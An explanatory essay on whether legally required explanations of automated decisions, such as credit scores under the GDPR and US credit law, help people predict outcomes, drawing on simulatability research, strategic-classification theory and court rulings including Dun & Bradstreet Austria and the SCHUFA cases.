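# Do Right-to-Explanation Laws Help People Predict Automated Decisions?

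## What it means for an explanation to predict a decision

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract at 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. But a Vienna court considered that the information the firm gave her, including a score, showed very good credit standing. The EU's Court of Justice answered that court's questions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

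Anyone who used that information to predict how the system would treat her would have been wrong. Laws in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere entitle people in her position to an explanation. For each of these laws, the question is whether a person who reads the required explanation can tell how the system would decide if their circumstances were different. A refused applicant who can tell knows whether a pay rise makes it worth applying again, or whether an error in the file is worth disputing.

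### Basic terms and a toy lender

An *automated decision* is one that software makes about a person with little or no human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is narrower and covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. A *right to explanation* legally entitles people to learn how or why an automated decision about them was reached.

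The remaining terms are easier to grasp with a lender small enough to check by hand. Suppose a lender scores every applicant with one formula:

points = income in thousands of euros − 10 × missed payments + 2 × years of credit history

The lender approves anyone with 60 points or more. An applicant with an income of 38,000 euros, one missed payment and six years of credit history scores 38 − 10 + 12 = 40 points, so the lender refuses the application.

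Some real scores work much like this. The German credit bureau SCHUFA calculates its new score by adding up points from twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999. But a bank combines that score with other data to make its own decision, rather than applying a pass mark to the score alone, so a person who can recompute the score still may not know what the bank will decide.

An *altered case* is the person's own case with one or more facts changed, for example a higher income or no missed payment. The *decision boundary* is the line in the space of possible cases where the system's answer changes from no to yes. For the toy lender, the boundary consists of every combination of facts worth exactly 60 points. The applicant is 20 points short and could reach 60 with an income of 58,000, with sixteen years of credit history, or with an income of 48,000 and a clean payment record.

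### How a true statement can predict wrongly

Suppose the lender writes to the applicant, "You missed a payment." The statement is true, and the missed payment did count against the applicant. It is arguably a *faithful explanation*, meaning one that reflects what drove the decision, whether or not it sounds convincing. But without the missed payment, the applicant would have 50 points and the lender would still refuse. The applicant would naturally infer that a clean record would have brought approval, because the letter doesn't give the size of the penalty or the distance to the boundary.

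A more informative letter might read, "With an income of 58,000 you would have been approved." This statement is also true, and it gives an exact figure. It is a *counterfactual explanation*, which states a change in the facts that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such statements as a way to inform people without disclosing how the system works inside. The table shows what two very literal readers would predict in six altered cases. One assumes the missed payment was the only reason for the refusal, and the other assumes 58,000 is a fixed income threshold.

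| Altered case | Points | Decision | Guess from "You missed a payment" | Guess from "With an income of 58,000..." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 50 | Refused | Approved (wrong) | Refused (right) |
| Income 48,000 | 50 | Refused | Refused (right) | Refused (right) |
| Income 48,000, no missed payment | 60 | Approved | Approved (right) | Refused (wrong) |
| Income 58,000 | 60 | Approved | Refused (wrong) | Approved (right) |
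| 16 years of credit history | 60 | Approved | Refused (wrong) | Refused (wrong) |
| Income 58,000, two missed payments | 50 | Refused | Refused (right) | Approved (wrong) |

Each reader gets three of six right, the average score from tossing a coin. Real readers are less literal and have some idea of how lenders behave, but neither letter contains the formula and the pass mark, which they would need to get all six right.

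The same thing happens with systems too complex to describe in a line. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes asking the language model GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there. It answered no, so the explanation led the reader to a wrong prediction even though it was factually correct and coherent.

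A faithful explanation does not fix this unless the reader can also use it. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw internal weights are perfectly faithful, since they are the model, but hardly anyone could predict an answer from them. The toy lender's formula is both faithful and usable. For a system with thousands of inputs, whoever writes the explanation has to leave most of the system out, and the choice of what to leave out determines which altered cases the reader will get wrong.

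### The predictive test

The *predictive test* checks whether an explanation makes someone better at predicting the system's decisions on altered cases. It comes from machine learning research, not law. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, outlined two tasks for human subjects. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and say what would have to change to produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, kept the name counterfactual simulation but asked participants to predict what the system would do with an edited version of the input. Their version is the relevant one here, and it works as follows.

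1. The system decides a case, and someone supplies an explanation of the decision.
2. The experimenter changes one or more facts to produce altered cases, runs the system on each, and hides the results.
3. A reader who knows the original case and its outcome, but not the explanation, predicts the decision on each altered case.
4. The reader then gets the explanation and predicts again.
5. The experimenter compares both sets of predictions with what the system did.

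Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, use this two-phase form for language models that answer questions about a text.

The result means little without the round in which readers get no explanation. If a lender refuses nine in ten of the altered cases, a reader who answers "refused" every time scores 90 percent without having learned anything. Hase and Bansal added three more safeguards. They kept the explained cases out of the test, because an explanation often gives away the answer to the case it explains. They made participants predict every case, because an explanation that covers only a few situations would otherwise look better than it is. They also balanced the cases between ones the system had got right and ones it had got wrong. For a lender, this stops a reader from scoring well just by judging who is likely to repay, which is a different skill from knowing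 what the lender's software will do.

The simplest measure is the *simulatability gain*:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A gain of ten points means more when there were only fifteen to be had than when there were fifty. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who wanted a score for the accounts that language models give of their own answers, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible. The result is the *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG):

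NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Suppose a reader predicts the decisions in 100 altered cases and gets 70 right without the explanation and 82 with it. The explanation cuts the number of errors from 30 to 18, so NSG is 12/30, or 0.40. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no help. If the reader had instead got only 64 right with the explanation, NSG would be −6/30, or −0.20, meaning the explanation made the predictions worse.

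The two measures can rank explanations differently. A reader who improves from 90 to 96 correct predictions out of 100 gains 6 points, half as many as in the earlier example, but has an NSG of 0.60. NSG is also very sensitive to single answers when the starting score is high. At 98 out of 100, one more correct answer is worth 0.50. Both measures show only the net change, so a gain of 12 may come from 12 corrected predictions, or from 20 corrected and 8 made wrong. For this reason, Hong and Roth also count improved and worsened predictions separately.

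An explanation's score depends heavily on which altered cases the experimenter picks. If every altered case for the toy applicant changed only the income, the 58,000 letter would earn a perfect score, because the threshold is 58,000 when everything else is held fixed. The letter's weakness appears only when two facts change together or when a fact it omits changes. Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier tests on this ground, and also for using incoherent cases (a 24-year-old with sixteen years of credit history would be one) and cases so different from the original that the reader needs knowledge the explanation doesn't contain. To avoid these problems, they take the altered cases from real records that differ from the original in at most two features.

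How much an explanation helps with prediction also depends on the reader. Many researchers now use language models as readers because human subjects are expensive; *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports tests with both. In the experiments of *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from models specially trained to explain themselves improved weak readers' predictions but made strong readers' predictions worse. A letter that helps a credit analyst predict decisions may not help the person who received it, who is the one with the legal right to an explanation.

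### Today's system and next year's

So far we have discussed *same-system prediction*, which means forecasting what the current system would decide on different facts. *Later-system prediction* means forecasting what the lender's system will decide at a future date, when the lender may have changed it. Applicants usually care about the later system, since it takes time to earn more or build up a record.

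Suppose the toy applicant follows the second letter and returns a year later with an income of 58,000. The credit history is now seven years long, so the score is 58 − 10 + 14 = 62, and the lender approves the application if its system is unchanged. An income of 56,000 would have been enough, because the extra year of history added two points. But if the lender has since raised the pass mark to 65, it refuses the applicant again, even though the letter was correct about the earlier system.

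Lenders do make such changes. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) note that lenders routinely retrain credit scoring models as the economy and borrowers' habits shift, and that explanations could cause a shift if enough borrowers acted on them. Researchers use the word *recourse* for steps a refused person can take to get the system to approve them. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows mathematically that these steps can stop working when the underlying data follow a trend, even if they come from methods designed to be robust.

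For example, when SCHUFA replaced scores that dated from 2016, some people's ratings fell although neither their finances nor their payment behaviour had changed. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the German consumer federation vzbv, collects their complaints. One person reported that their rating rose under the old system and fell sharply a day later under the new one. The federation selected striking cases, so they don't indicate how common this was. They still show that a perfect understanding of the old score would not have been enough to predict the new one.

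Wachter and colleagues recognized this difficulty and tied their proposal to the current decision-making model. They suggested that a lender could either freeze the model for the individual, so that the old system judges the new application, or promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated condition within a set period. Either would turn later-system prediction back into same-system prediction, at some cost to the lender if the old model is out of date. Without such a commitment, an NSG measured on the current system is evidence only about that system.

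### What the laws prescribe

Legislators have mostly prescribed the form an explanation must take, and have not required that it enable the reader to predict anything. The prescribed forms differ a good deal.

| Family of law | Form of explanation |
|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Meaningful information about the logic involved in the decision |
| US credit law | An adverse action notice with the principal reasons for the refusal |
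| Newer laws on automated decisions, such as the EU's AI Act | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |

An *adverse action notice* is the statement a US lender must give a person it refuses credit or treats less favorably. The *principal reasons* are the few factors that counted most against the applicant. The *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary on the US rules from the federal consumer finance regulator (the CFPB), allows a lender to name a factor without describing how or why it counted. The toy lender could therefore write "length of credit history" without saying whether six years was too short or too long. In the EU, the Court of Justice has suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is much closer to a statement about altered cases.

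## Arguments for and against judging explanations by prediction

Whether a law's explanations should help people predict decisions depends on what the explanations are for. Wachter and colleagues named three aims for the person affected: to understand why the system reached its decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a better result next time. Only the third requires prediction, though prediction also bears on the other two.

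### Three aims of an explanation

An applicant who wants a different answer next time needs to know how the lender would decide if their circumstances changed. Wachter and colleagues warn that changing one factor can change others. A new job may raise someone's income but also reset their time with their current employer, so a lender that counts both may still refuse. To plan well, applicants need to predict the effect of combined changes.

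Understanding is less closely tied to prediction. Buijsman (2026) notes in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that on most philosophical accounts, grasping an explanation makes someone better at predicting the thing explained. A reader whose predictions don't improve at all has probably not learned much about the system. But good predictions don't prove understanding, since a broker who has seen thousands of a lender's decisions may forecast the next one very well without knowing the reason for any of them.

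When someone contests a decision, it matters what they dispute. Suppose the missed payment in the toy applicant's file belongs to someone else. Correcting the error wouldn't be enough to get the applicant a loan, though it would be if they earned 48,000 euros. The applicant would also have to find the error first. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that the GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data but doesn't require a firm to say which records most influenced a decision, so a person may have to check tens of thousands of items.

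Prediction also matters more for some kinds of challenge than for others. If the lender corrects the data and runs the software again, an applicant who knows how the software treats the correction can predict the new decision. That knowledge helps little if an employee decides the case without the software, because the applicant then has to persuade the employee.

### Reasons to use the test

The most developed philosophical argument for a right to explanation is in Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022). It rests on *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to further them within an institution. People need to have a say in the rules, plan around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. This matters most in institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them. Vredenburgh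 includes some private institutions, because the goods they distribute are too important to go without.

One example is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The city used its scores to help decide whom to fire, and the fired teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. The remaining teachers would have had little idea how to keep their jobs the following year.

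Planning is the part of self-advocacy that most clearly needs prediction. Vredenburgh argues that planning requires causal explanations, which tell people what they would have to do to get the result they want. Accountability also supports planning, because people have little reason to spend years building a credit record if a clerical error can undo it and nobody will fix the error.

This only partly supports the predictive test. The causal explanations Vredenburgh has in mind describe what makes people in general more likely to repay a loan and, at a high level, the lender's rules. Unlike counterfactual explanations, they don't link a particular model's inputs to its outputs. An applicant with such an explanation would probably predict decisions better than one without any, but could still be wrong about borderline cases.

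Some philosophers doubt that there should be a general right to explanation. Cordasco and Véliz (2026), in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, answer the argument from self-advocacy. An explanation can serve self-advocacy only if it is true and people can check it. They argue that demanding such explanations reduces accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria along the way. They conclude that explanations for such decisions need some other basis, such as legality, fairness or trust. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases the right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what its supporters want. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead.

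These objections matter most to someone drafting a new law. Where the right already exists, the predictive test can help settle part of the dispute. Taylor argues that the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. That argument becomes stronger if explanations of complex systems hardly ever improve prediction, and weaker if they improve it with little loss of accuracy.

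The rule-of-law argument is much older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), law should be public so that people can work out what it requires and plan accordingly. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote in 1944 that fixed rules, announced beforehand, let people "foresee with fair certainty how the authority will use its coercive powers". Kogelmann (2026) reports that philosophers and legal theorists still commonly accept Hayek's reason for valuing the rule of law, that it lets people plan their lives. Hayek's standard is close to the predictive test applied to a government. It also covers later-system prediction, because the usual requirements of the rule of law include stable rules.

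The argument applies directly to a tax office or a welfare agency. A bank that refuses a loan isn't coercing anyone, so extending the argument to banks requires Vredenburgh's further premise that people cannot reasonably do without what the bank offers.

The test is also practical, because regulators can measure prediction much more easily than they can measure whether an explanation is "meaningful". Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, examines the EU's consumer credit directive, which entitles borrowers to an explanation of the "logic" of an automated assessment and its "significance" and "effects". These words could cover anything from a bare notice that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas. Lawyers could argue indefinitely about whether "With an income of 58,000 you would have been approved" is meaningful, but they could count how many of 100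 altered cases its readers predict correctly. A regulator would have to choose the cases and the kind of reader in advance, since the score depends on both.

### Predictable decisions without a justification

Górski argues that contesting a decision requires a justification, which a technical explanation doesn't provide. The argument rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reached a conclusion (the context of discovery) and the reasons that support it (the context of justification). Nobody expects a judge to report which neurons fired during deliberation. A refused borrower likewise needs the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument connecting them. Górski calls technical explanations without these a "regulatory fiction", because the lender formally complies but the borrower gains nothing.

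A person can predict a decision without knowing whether it is justified. If the toy lender published its formula and pass mark, a careful reader could predict every decision and reach an NSG of 1, but still wouldn't know why the formula gives one missed payment the same weight as 10,000 euros of income, or whether people who miss one payment really are that much less likely to repay. Buijsman points out that a person can accept all the facts behind a decision and still dispute the reasoning, but only if they know what the reasoning was.

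Some employers use credit scores to screen job applicants. An applicant who knows this can predict that a low score will mean rejection. But Vredenburgh observes that the applicant is unlikely to know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the score is a doubtful sign of it. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs whose applications included personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Most people with the same information but no lawyer in the family would probably have done nothing.

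However, a justification can be persuasive and have little to do with how the software works. Suppose a bank justifies a refusal by citing its duty to lend responsibly and the applicant's missed payment, when its software refused mainly because of the applicant's postcode. The letter might satisfy a lawyer, but running the same application with a different postcode would show that it left out the main reason. Such a check matters more if language models write the justifications, as Górski suggests they could, because he acknowledges that they are prone to present false information as fact. Górski also wants borrowers to receive "actionable knowledge", and advice is hardly actionable if following it doesn't affect the system's decision as the borrower expects.

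Sometimes knowing the rule is enough to start a successful challenge. The Australian government's algorithm for detecting welfare overpayments assumed that people earned their annual income evenly across the year. Many claimants had seasonal or irregular work, so the algorithm credited them with income in periods when they had earned little or nothing. According to Vredenburgh, public awareness campaigns about the method allowed people to correct mistaken debt notices without a detailed account of their own cases. Once they knew the method, they could predict what the system would do and see why it was wrong. Where the fault is less obvious, as with the credit scores, Górski's objection still applies and people also need reasons.

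A related problem is that people can predict an unjust rule perfectly. A lender that refuses everyone over 50 could explain its rule in one sentence, and that explanation would get a perfect score for prediction. Rule-of-law theorists accept this limit. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, for example, insisted on keeping the rule of law separate from democracy, human rights and social justice. Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, was more hopeful, believing that having to explain and justify decisions generally pulls them "toward goodness". Waldron, in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, describes the idea that good legal form discourages injustice as very controversial. It is easier to defend the more modest reply that people find it much harder to challenge a secret age limit than one they know about.

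Waldron also argues that predictability is only part of the rule of law. Before a government imposes a serious loss on someone, that person should have an impartial hearing, a chance to present evidence and argument, and reasons that address what they said. An explanation that arrives with an automated decision cannot address the person's arguments, because they haven't had a chance to make any.

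A further difficulty is that people cannot change some decisive facts, such as their age. Telling a 55-year-old that the lender would have approved them at 50 does not help them plan. But Górski notes that such an explanation can reveal that a model discriminates by age, which the person can use in legal proceedings. It may also save the person from spending a year trying to satisfy a lender that will refuse them anyway. Researchers could therefore report accuracy separately for facts that people can change, to show whether an explanation helps them plan, and for fixed facts, to show whether it helps them detect discrimination.

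### Gaming

Firms worry that people who can predict a system will manipulate it, and Wachter and colleagues list this among the main barriers to a right to explanation. How serious the problem is depends on what people change. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, and its score only estimates this. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) calls a response to the rule *improvement* if it changes the trait the decision-maker cares about, and *gaming* if it changes only the score.

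The toy applicant could raise the score to 60 through improvement or gaming. Moving to a job that pays 58,000 euros would be improvement, because it also makes the applicant better able to repay. If the lender measures credit history by the oldest account on file, being added to a relative's sixteen-year-old card would be gaming, because it raises the score without making the applicant more likely to repay.

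For a decision rule *f*, Miller and colleagues measure the overall effect as follows:

I(*f*) = average level of the trait after people adapt to *f* − average level before

Miller and colleagues say the rule encourages improvement if I(*f*) is above zero and gaming otherwise. In their main example, a software company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. This is improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but gaming if good engineers merely tend to contribute more, because the extra contributions then make nobody better at the job. The data on applicants can look the same in both cases, so the company has to find out what causes what. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is, in general, as hard as discovering the causal relationships among the variables.

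Avoiding features that are only symptoms of the trait doesn't fully solve the problem either. Miller and colleagues show that a rule based on a symptom can still encourage improvement if changing the symptom along with its cause is easier than faking the symptom alone. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops the assumption that someone has already sorted the features into causes and symptoms. In its model, gaming and improvement occur together, and where gaming occurs depends on the rule in use.

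Keeping a rule secret discourages improvement as well as gaming, because people who don't know what counts have less reason to work on it. Vredenburgh answers the gaming objection by recommending explanations that describe causes. For example, if a university ranking counts recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare, universities can raise their rank by building facilities that don't help students. An explanation of what improves student welfare would let them work on that instead.

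But this answer can conflict with the predictive test. If the software counts facilities, a university that improves welfare in other ways will rank lower than it expects. People can use an explanation of causes to predict the system well only when the system itself scores causes, and the proof by Miller and colleagues indicates that such a system is hard to build.

Gaming is not always harmful, either. Miller and colleagues cite the view that people can legitimately exercise control over a decision rule, even in ways that count as gaming under their definition. A reliable borrower who uses a relative's old card to get past a crude rule may cost the lender nothing. The risk also varies widely between features, since it is easier to borrow someone else's credit history than to erase a missed payment. These differences may justify withholding certain details, but they are a weak argument for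 withholding everything applicants could use to predict a decision.

### What passing the test would show about a law

A law usually sets a minimum, and some lenders will tell people more than it requires, so a fair test of the law uses the least informative explanation that complies. If ordinary readers predict the system's decisions better with that explanation than without it, the law gives people information they can use to plan, at least for the kinds of system and changes to a case that were tested. Better predictions would also be some evidence that the explanations describe the software faithfully, since a false account would tend to mislead readers.

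Passing a prediction test would not show that the decisions are fair or lawful, or that anyone will listen to an objection. A lender might have the wrong data about someone who predicts its decisions perfectly. Passing also would not show how the lender will decide next year, unless the law also restricts changes to the system.

If explanations failed to help people predict decisions, the failure would be a serious problem for a law meant to help people plan, but less serious for one meant to help them contest decisions. "You missed a payment" does little to help people predict what a lender would decide if the facts were different, but someone who had never missed a payment would learn from it that the lender's records were wrong.

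## What EU law requires people to be told

The GDPR requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and courts have spent years working out what that covers. In one sentence of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice allows, but does not require, telling people how a change in their data would have affected the decision.

### The text of the GDPR

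When a decision falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, Articles 13, 14 and 15 all require meaningful information about the logic involved, together with the "significance" and "envisaged consequences" of the processing for the person. Articles 13 and 14 oblige the *controller*, the body that decides how to use personal data, to provide this information without being asked. Article 13 applies when the controller collects the data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets them from somewhere else. Article 15 lets the person ask for the information, including after a decision.

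Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to the decisions it covers, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. The article doesn't mention an explanation, but Recital 71, part of the preamble, refers to a right to "an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves.

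"Envisaged consequences" is the most promising of these phrases for someone who wants to know what the decision would be if the facts were different. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said this information should come with "real, tangible examples". Their example was a car insurer whose app compares fictional drivers, one of whom accelerates fast and brakes late, to show how driving habits affect the premium. A customer could learn from such an app how the insurer treats cases other than their own. But the guidelines don't bind courts, and the Court of Justice said in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the questions before it did not concern this part of the provision.

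Between 2016 and 2018, scholars argued about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that it would create one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that the only explicit mention was in the non-binding recital. They also pointed out that Articles 13 and 14 apply when a controller obtains the data, before there is any decision to explain, and they read the same words in Article 15 as covering only how the system works in general. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is "meaningful" only if it helps the person use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. In 2025, the Court of Justice took a position close to Selbst and Powles's when it found that Article 15 contains a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result.

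### When a score counts as a decision

A credit bureau can say that it makes no decision, because it only sends a score and the bank chooses whether to lend. If so, neither Article 22 nor the duty to explain applies to the score. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) compares the result to ping-pong, because banks sent refused customers to SCHUFA, and SCHUFA answered that the decision was the bank's.

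The Court of Justice largely ended this in December 2023 in Case C-634/21. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the credit bureau SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the person would have nobody to ask, since the bureau would deny having decided anything and the bank would not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

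The ruling requires the bureau to explain its score, but an applicant also needs to know how the lender uses that score. Suppose a bureau calculates the toy lender's points and the lender then applies the pass mark of 60. The bureau has to explain how it arrived at the applicant's score of 40. The applicant may learn from this that 10,000 euros of extra income adds 10 points, but not whether 50 points is enough for a loan. The lender sets the pass mark, and the GDPR requires the lender to explain its decision only if that decision is also solely automated.

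It may be hard for people to work out even how a change in their circumstances would affect their score. Mondaq's *Revisiting the CJEU's ruling on CRA scoring and data retention* describes how SCHUFA assigns each person to a group with comparable characteristics and predicts that they will behave similarly. A change in one fact could therefore move someone to a different group, and they can't foresee the effect without knowing how SCHUFA defines the groups.

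### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The customer who was refused a 10-euro phone contract, whom the court papers call CK, first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of its assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already given her a score and said that the calculation gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

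In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK did not enable her to understand how the firm had arrived at the score. The decision became final, but the firm provided nothing further. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, and the city refused, saying the firm had already done enough. She then sued in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to help it determine exactly what the firm had to hand over.

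According to the expert, the firm should give CK the personal data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the firm should also list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account.

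With this information, CK could have calculated her score for any change in her circumstances, provided she could use the formula. If the list had also shown the facts behind each score, it would have contained nearly everything needed for a predictive test.

The Court of Justice did not adopt the list. It held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, and let her understand which of her data the firm used. A controller must explain its system even if the system is complex. Providing only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

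The ruling does not prevent a firm from publishing a simple formula in full and explaining what it means. The toy lender, for example, could print its whole rule on one line. For a complicated system, though, the Court preferred an explanation people can follow to a complete one, so the firm decides what to omit.

The shortest explanation the toy lender might send is: "We used your income, your missed payments and the length of your credit history. Higher income and a longer history count in your favour, and missed payments count against you." This describes the procedure and names the data. A refused applicant could correctly predict from it that a lower income would still mean refusal, but not whether any improvement would be large enough to change the decision, which is what they would want to know.

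The Court also said that the main purpose of the information is to let people state their point of view and contest the decision. It did not mention helping them plan their next application. A court that follows this reasoning will ask whether CK could have challenged her refusal, and it has less reason to ask whether she could have predicted what would happen if she moved house or got a better job.

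The favourable information CK received contradicted the refusal. Under the ruling, if the refusal was based on a separate profile, she has a right of access to that profile, and Dun & Bradstreet must explain why its result differed from the one it had communicated to her. A firm therefore cannot satisfy the law by explaining a calculation other than the one that produced the decision.

The Court held that the right to an explanation is not absolute, but that a firm cannot withhold information simply because it regards it as a trade secret. The firm must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's data. The Court also held that the GDPR does not permit an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would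 endanger a business secret.

This procedure gives a judge or regulator access to the firm's full method. They could then run altered cases through it to see whether the explanation would mislead a reader, though the ruling doesn't require them to.

### The sentence about variation

In paragraph 62 of the judgment, the Court said that for the kind of profiling CK had faced, the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. This comes close to a counterfactual explanation.

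The sentence binds firms very little. "Could" leaves the choice to the national court, and "inter alia" means there are other acceptable ways to explain. The sentence also describes only what is sufficient, so a firm that provides such a statement has a good argument that it has complied, but a firm that explains its procedure in some other intelligible way has not broken the law by leaving the statement out. The Court did not repeat the point in its formal answer to the Vienna court or in the operative part at the end of the judgment.

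The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), puts this slightly more strongly and states that information about variation "could in particular be appropriate". The release is marked as unofficial and not binding on the Court. According to the release, a ruling of this kind also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, including courts outside Austria. The binding part is the duty to explain the procedure and principles intelligibly.

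Even a firm that chose this route could satisfy the sentence without telling people much. The Court's example of a "result" is a credit profile, so a bureau might describe the change in score without mentioning the contract. "With 10,000 euros more income, you would have scored 50 instead of 40" describes the effect of a variation, but the applicant still doesn't know whether 50 is enough. The sentence also doesn't specify which variations, or how many, a firm should describe, so the firm could choose the ones that reveal least.

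National courts can go further. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a German regional court ordered SCHUFA to state, for each item of data it had used, what the claimant's score would have been without that item. The toy applicant's score would be 50 points without the missed payment and 28 without the six years of credit history. A reader who knows that the points are added together can work out that the missed payment took off 10 points and the credit history added 12, or 2 points a year. The reader can then calculate the score in many altered cases, but still doesn't know the pass mark.

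Other courts were less demanding. In November 2025 the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had referred C-634/21 to the Court of Justice, ruled on the case of a consumer whose loan application had failed after SCHUFA gave them a score of 85.96 percent. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the court found SCHUFA had failed to explain the specific factors and weights behind the score. The court required an explanation of how that one score was composed, but not of other possible scores.

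The Bamberg Higher Regional Court, whose district includes Bayreuth, took a much narrower view of when Article 22 applies. It held in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) that the automated decision must take legal effect directly, without a third party making its own decision first, so creating or transmitting a score is not enough.

### The German ruling of October 2026

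Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, addressed these disagreements on 21 October 2026. The fullest account is *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, by the lawyer Pfitzer (2026). In the lead case, a man had asked SCHUFA for information. In October 2023 he received a letter with a table of every score SCHUFA had sent its clients about him over the previous twelve months. For each score, the table also gave a rating level, the probability that he would meet his obligations, and risk ratings for types of data such as past payment problems and the length of his credit history.

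The appeal court found that SCHUFA had sent one bank probabilities about this man ranging from 2.13 to 22.43 percent. The letter did not explain the differences, and he had no way of knowing which of his circumstances, if any, had changed in between. He could hardly have predicted what SCHUFA would tell the same bank next time even if his circumstances stayed the same, let alone if they changed.

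The regional court in Chemnitz dismissed his request to know how SCHUFA had calculated the scores. On appeal, the Dresden Higher Regional Court ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the criteria that influenced the score "most strongly" and to explain the score's informative value (*Aussagekraft*). It did not require SCHUFA to disclose the algorithm.

The Federal Court set this order aside and sent the case back to Dresden, along with three parallel cases. It considered the phrases "most strongly" and "informative value" too vague. The Dresden court had also considered it irrelevant whether the score had affected the man. But according to the Federal Court, he is entitled to an explanation only if a third party relied decisively on the score in making, performing or ending a contract. The man had also received a "base score" of 20.22 percent, which SCHUFA says it never sends to third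 parties. If that is true, SCHUFA doesn't have to explain it. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court likewise held in VwGH (2026) that people have a right to this information only if there is an Article 22 decision, which can exist when a score plays a decisive role in someone else's decision.

The person who wants the explanation has to prove that the score was decisive, but the Federal Court made this much easier. The person must show that the bureau sent a score to a company, and that the company, or one affiliated with it, made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. Courts then presume that the score was decisive unless the bureau undermines that presumption. Pointing out that banking law obliges banks to check creditworthiness themselves isn't enough, since that duty doesn't show how much weight a bank gives the score in practice. Pfitzer lists six higher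 regional courts that had set stricter standards.

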